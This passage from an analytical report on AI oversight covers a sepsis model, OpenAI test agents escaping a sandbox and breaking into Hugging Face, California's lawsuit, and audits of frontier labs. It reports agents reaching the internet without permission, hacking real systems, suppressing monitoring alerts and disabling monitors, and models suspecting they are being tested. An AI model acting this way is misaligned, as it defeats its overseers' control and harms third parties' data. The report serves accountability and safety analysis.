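The failed link was between the developer's tests and each hospital's decision to switch the model on. Epic's figures were available, but they described other patients and a different definition of sepsis. Hospitals could have run the model silently for a few months and compared its scores with what happened to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that many US health systems adopt such tools without doing any validation of their own. Local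 checks matter because the first model's performance varied so much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that its area under the curve in later outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It trains the model on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

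| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one in all four systems, and the results were roughly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The thresholds also varied so widely that Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's. The study covers only the accuracy of the predictions, so it doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives.

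Health care organisations have also been slow to adopt the repaired version. The multicentre test was published more than three years after the second version was released. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still had the first. A published finding can lead a developer to fix its product, but some customers may keep using the old version.

### The Hugging Face incident

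In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when their agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. Constantin reported that the company ran it on many training runs and on most of the work its staff did with coding agents, but not on these evaluations, because the company had underestimated the research model.

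This was circular, because the evaluations were meant to find out what the models could do and what safeguards they would need. A test designed to reveal unknown abilities should be among the most closely monitored work in the company, because surprising results are likely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

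Nor was the missing monitor the only problem. Staff saw signs of trouble several times before the break-in, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
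| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Agents' activity had brought down a shared internal service | The security team repaired the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping test runs, and the next day linked the activity to Hugging Face |

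Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

On 5 July the security team treated the outage as a technical fault that needed a technical repair. They did not know what colleagues had seen in May, so they had little reason to ask whether agents would find another way out. The on-call staff in June had more information and the clearest chance to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

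OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic. The company improved its monitors after studying this incident, an advantage the July versions would not have had. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, which did not happen in June.

Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI had relied on a fixed assessment made at the start of the test. He said any new capability that appears during a long task should prompt a fresh decision on whether to continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). He commented three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, before most details were public, but the later timeline largely supports him.

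OpenAI is extending its monitoring and writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. The rule on restarts may matter most, because the evaluations that led to the break-in resumed after an incomplete repair.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks beforehand, and that it misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests. No court has ruled on these claims.

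OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July and to stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI is right that the problem extends to other labs. After the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. But a widespread problem is also easier to foresee, which may help the state's case.

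The two sides seem to agree that OpenAI had early warnings and acted on them too late. They disagree on whether the company should have foreseen the attack and whether it deceived the public. The state is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

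The complaint also casts doubt on the repairs, because more monitoring is of limited value if the monitored agents can switch it off. According to Boone, the complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### The failed links compared

| Case | Link that failed | Evidence beforehand | Who could have acted | What changed |
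|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Risk mapping to testing, then testing to release | Staff discussions of sycophancy; testers' unease | The people who approved the launch | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a launch |
| Grok, May 2025 | Review to deployment | A similar incident in February | Whoever controlled access to the live instructions | Stricter review; published instructions |
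| Grok, July 2025 | Testing to deployment, as far as xAI's account shows | The failure in May | The team that changed the code | Old code removed; system reworked |
| Epic sepsis model | Developer's tests to the hospital's decision | Epic's figures, based on a different definition | Hospitals, before switching it on; Epic | A second version trained on local records |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Monitoring to mitigation, then repair to restart | Warnings in May, June and early July | On-call staff, security leaders and managers of the evaluations | Wider monitoring; rules on escalation and restarts |

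Better tests alone would not have been enough in most of these cases. The GPT-4o testers and the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents in May had useful information, but it did not change the company's decisions. The sepsis model is the main exception, because many hospitals had never produced the evidence they needed. The early repairs at xAI and OpenAI were also too narrow. Each company dealt with the failure it had just seen and was unprepared for the related one that followed.

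### Limits of incident reports

These cases include only failures that someone noticed and reported. People noticed Grok's answers because it gave them in public, and Hugging Face discovered an intruder on its own servers. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice in private chats might never attract a reporter. According to Xinhua, the California complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. If both figures count the same kind of incident, the public knew about at most a third of them.

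Companies also write many of the accounts of their own failures. Almost everything known about the GPT-4o decision comes from OpenAI, and xAI's explanations are only a few paragraphs long. Detailed reports can make a company look worse than a competitor that publishes little. The sepsis study is different because the Michigan researchers had their own patient records and could find the problem without Epic's permission.

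Outside investigators had less freedom in the Hugging Face case. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt's summary of the report says OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which excludes all the warnings in May, June and early July. The investigation therefore helps show what the agents did but not why staff let the tests continue. METR argues in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full inquiry would also examine whether the planned repairs address the root causes, and could take weeks or months.

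Hindsight also makes the alert of 27 June look decisive, but OpenAI's on-call staff may have handled hundreds of alerts that month, nearly all of them harmless. Without knowing how many alerts they handled, a reader cannot tell whether they were careless or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

Successful prevention is the hardest thing to see. Suppose one company's release gate stops 95 of 100 dangerous releases, while another company attempts only ten and stops five. Both have five public failures, although the first gate is much more effective. An outsider could not tell the gates apart from incident reports alone. They would also need each company's record of the releases it delayed or cancelled, which companies rarely publish.

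## Audits and outside reviews of the process

An auditor with access to a company's records could count the dangerous releases the company stopped, which readers of incident reports cannot do. How much the auditor learns depends on what the audit covers and which records the company shares.

### Three levels of audit

An auditor can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the organisation makes decisions. Francesca Gomez and four colleagues compare these levels in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

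In a model-level audit, auditors check whether the company's tests reveal what the model can do and whether its filters hold up under attack. A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as who can reach an unreleased version, what the logs record, and whether anyone acts on alerts. In a governance-level audit, auditors find out who may approve a release, what those people knew at the time, and whether the company kept its public commitments.

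| Level | Cost | Delay to release | How fast findings go out of date | What the audit cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High; needs scarce specialists and repeated tests | High; can hold up the release itself | Fast | Whether someone could steal the model |
| Systems | Medium; ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of it | Medium | Moderately fast | How often attacks on the model succeed |
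| Decisions | Low; mostly interviews and documents | Low | Slowly | Whether the technical controls work |
| All three together | High | Medium | Slowly | How far the whole depends on the records supplied |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. A finding about a model can become outdated as soon as someone invents a new attack or the company trains a new version, while a board's powers may stay the same for years.

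The cheapest audit is also the easiest to pass with paperwork alone. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a US credit agency that had risk registers and written incident procedures. Its staff had still left known flaws unpatched, and attackers used them in a huge data breach in 2017.

The invented bank's auditors worked mostly at the governance level, and they found that nobody had repeated the tests after the model changed. Testing the assistant would not have revealed that lapse. But the auditors could not determine from the records whether the new version leaked data, so someone still had to run the tests.

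Good behaviour in model-level tests is also weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, because the model may consider that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one model often considered this possibility.

### Who audits, how often and with which records

In-house auditors know the company and already work behind its security controls. But outsiders may think the company is judging its own work, and an auditor who came from the safety team could end up auditing controls they designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share secrets with it. If the firm also sells consultancy to the company, it has a reason to be lenient.

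Gomez and colleagues favour combining internal and outside auditors, with an internal head of audit who reports to the board and brings in specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with internal staff. This arrangement needs clear rules about who follows up each finding, because otherwise each group may leave it to the other. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

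Across industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. That is slow for a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, which would mean roughly three releases between annual audits. They propose keeping the yearly cycle for governance and adding audits after an incident or when a model crosses a threshold. Software could continuously check stable controls such as access rights and logging, but it would also need to be audited.

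More frequent audits take time from the engineers who also have to fix what the auditors find. Auditors can do a faster, narrower review in six to eight weeks, but even that may be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level, so even a six-week review that began that day would have ended after the release.

Access to records determines how strong a conclusion the auditors can draw:

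| Records | What auditors can judge from them |
|---|---|
| Policies, organisation charts and board minutes | What the company intends |
| Procedures and system documents | Whether the controls are well designed |
| Interviews, walkthroughs and incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Logs, test results and the model itself | Whether the technical controls work |

Boeing had written procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits of the work found that staff systematically failed to follow them. A reviewer who read only the procedures would have missed this.

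The most informative records are also the most dangerous to share, since a thief could misuse a model's weights and an attacker could learn from a description of its defences. Companies can reduce the danger with secure rooms, supervised sessions and time limits. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

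### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required one kind of AI audit since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The central measure is the impact ratio:

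impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 85 of 500 women (17%). The impact ratio for women is 17/20, or 0.85. In US discrimination cases, lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum and does not require an employer to change or drop a tool that scores badly, so an auditor's finding of serious bias may trigger only publication.

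In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers as a job applicant would and recorded whether they could find the required documents. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

These figures may reflect widespread noncompliance, but they don't prove it, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if its score is the only criterion, counts for more than any other, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. If the invented bank scored applicants with software but told recruiters to give the score no more weight than the interview, it could conclude that it didn't need an audit, and it would not have to publish that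 conclusion.

A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The same 18 audits fit very different stories, assuming that the law covered all the employers that posted one:

| Share of the 391 employers covered by the law | Employers that should have posted an audit | Share of them that did |
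|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 20% | about 78 | 23% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |

Employers' discretion over whether the law applies also affects which audits are published. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply and keep the result private. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

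In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement depends largely on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

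The 17 cases are only "potential" because outsiders cannot tell from a company's website how its recruiters use a score. The Comptroller's review is good evidence that the city's checks were too superficial, but not of how many employers broke the law. A modest fix would be to require employers that use hiring software but consider themselves exempt to publish their reason, which inspectors could then check.

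### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a review of a frontier developer, by contrast, it is clear which company and models are covered, but there is no formula like the impact ratio for deciding whether the models are safe.

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the models the company had by 15 July, including one that only its staff used. The first main section is about misalignment in high-stakes settings, where models could do great damage by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low.

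Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and it expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It expects its safeguards to stop most of the remaining routes to catastrophe, considers its list of threats sufficient, and thinks the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low.

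Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model had a hidden misalignment that affected everything it did. The argument therefore depends on such misalignment being rare, or on the models being too weak to exploit it.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who describe it as "relatively lightweight". They based the review solely on the internal version of the risk report, which contains material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

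METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

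This agreement is much less reassuring than "METR confirms low risk" would imply. The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited weakens with every stronger model, so Anthropic would need to make it again each time. If the methods cannot detect a higher risk, the next report could also conclude that the risk is low even if it is not. The finding about monitoring shows that even modest access can add useful information, because someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view.

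METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different section of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as negative in its summary. METR recommended better surveys and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

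### What closer access added

METR's 2026 reviews drew on very different amounts of information. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

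For the next version, in September, METR (2026) also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed an Anthropic employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

By November METR had extensive access to private data for its review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside judgment on this is useful to a governance workflow because the company's safeguards are supposed to depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The October and November reviews cover different risks, so they do not prove that access caused the sharper finding,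 though it probably helped.

The public can check little of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted material. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the omission more serious, because another expert might have read the same data differently.

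After a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. These include an estimate that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

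Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, before METR had started reading, staff assembling transcripts for it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

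After the request for records exposed a gap in the first search, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result is reassuring, though it depends on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models.

### Assessors inside the company

Most outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose during development. The risk also depends partly on the company's monitors and how people respond to them, and a tester who sees only the final model learns little about either.

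In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, desks and what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies had also signed the White House accord, in which the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The terms differ considerably from one assessor to the next:

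| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
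| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data from that run | Independent, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Redactions possible; no results on models that only staff use |
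| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems visible inside a model during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Some of the information about the terms on Anthropic's side comes from press reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes the lack of a veto, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions the right to redact.

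OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company's pilot with Transluce appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve who takes part. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

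The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the worst incident of the year involved an unreleased model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, the public report could not include the result. But the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people who oversee the company will see them.

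Under an unusual restriction, Apollo may publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from a mistaken remark, but it could also suppress the kind of evidence that mattered most in July, such as an engineer's account of a warning that nobody passed on. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

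In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and its choice of assessors, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. He also argues that Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an audit. That seems right, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. The work may still make the models safer, but it should not count as an independent check.

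METR's task at OpenAI is narrower, but METR has more freedom within it. It can set its own priorities for the run under review and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. A deep study of one run may find more than a brief review of everything, but it should not be treated as an assessment of the rest of OpenAI.

### Independence and access

The writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

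Anthropic's standard for evaluators is mostly financial. They should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. The standard does not cover friendships or who can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

METR's record gives some reason to doubt that its ties have made it lenient. Twice in a year, it told Anthropic that a report did not support its own conclusion, and it published its suspicion that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. These findings embarrassed a company whose cooperation METR needs, but they don't show what METR might have found if it didn't need that cooperation. Gyges's point about authority also holds regardless of METR's motives. METR's main leverage is publication, and Anthropic controls part of what it can publish.

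Formal independence does not guarantee a useful audit. New York's law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, yet the audits done under it provide little information about hiring software in general. The Michigan researchers had independent data about sepsis patients, but nobody outside a frontier developer has such data about its training runs, so outsiders must accept access on the company's terms or get none.

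At present, access is probably worth some loss of independence. Without the internal report, METR would have had a more favorable view of Anthropic's monitoring, and without the request for transcripts, the fourth incident might have stayed hidden. But greater access also means that more of the evidence is confidential. The October review relied on one document and appeared without redactions, while the November assessment drew on far more material and redactions removed most of its best evidence.

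In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Even honest, independent auditors with full access could therefore disagree. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot work out who is right or develop a better method. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

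Some evidence has to stay secret, because a description of a weak monitor could help an attacker. But the company need not be the only one to decide what to withhold. A public body with security clearance and no commercial stake could read the full version, question the assessors and report whether anything redacted would change the conclusion. The British MPs asked for something close to this when they requested METR's unredacted report.
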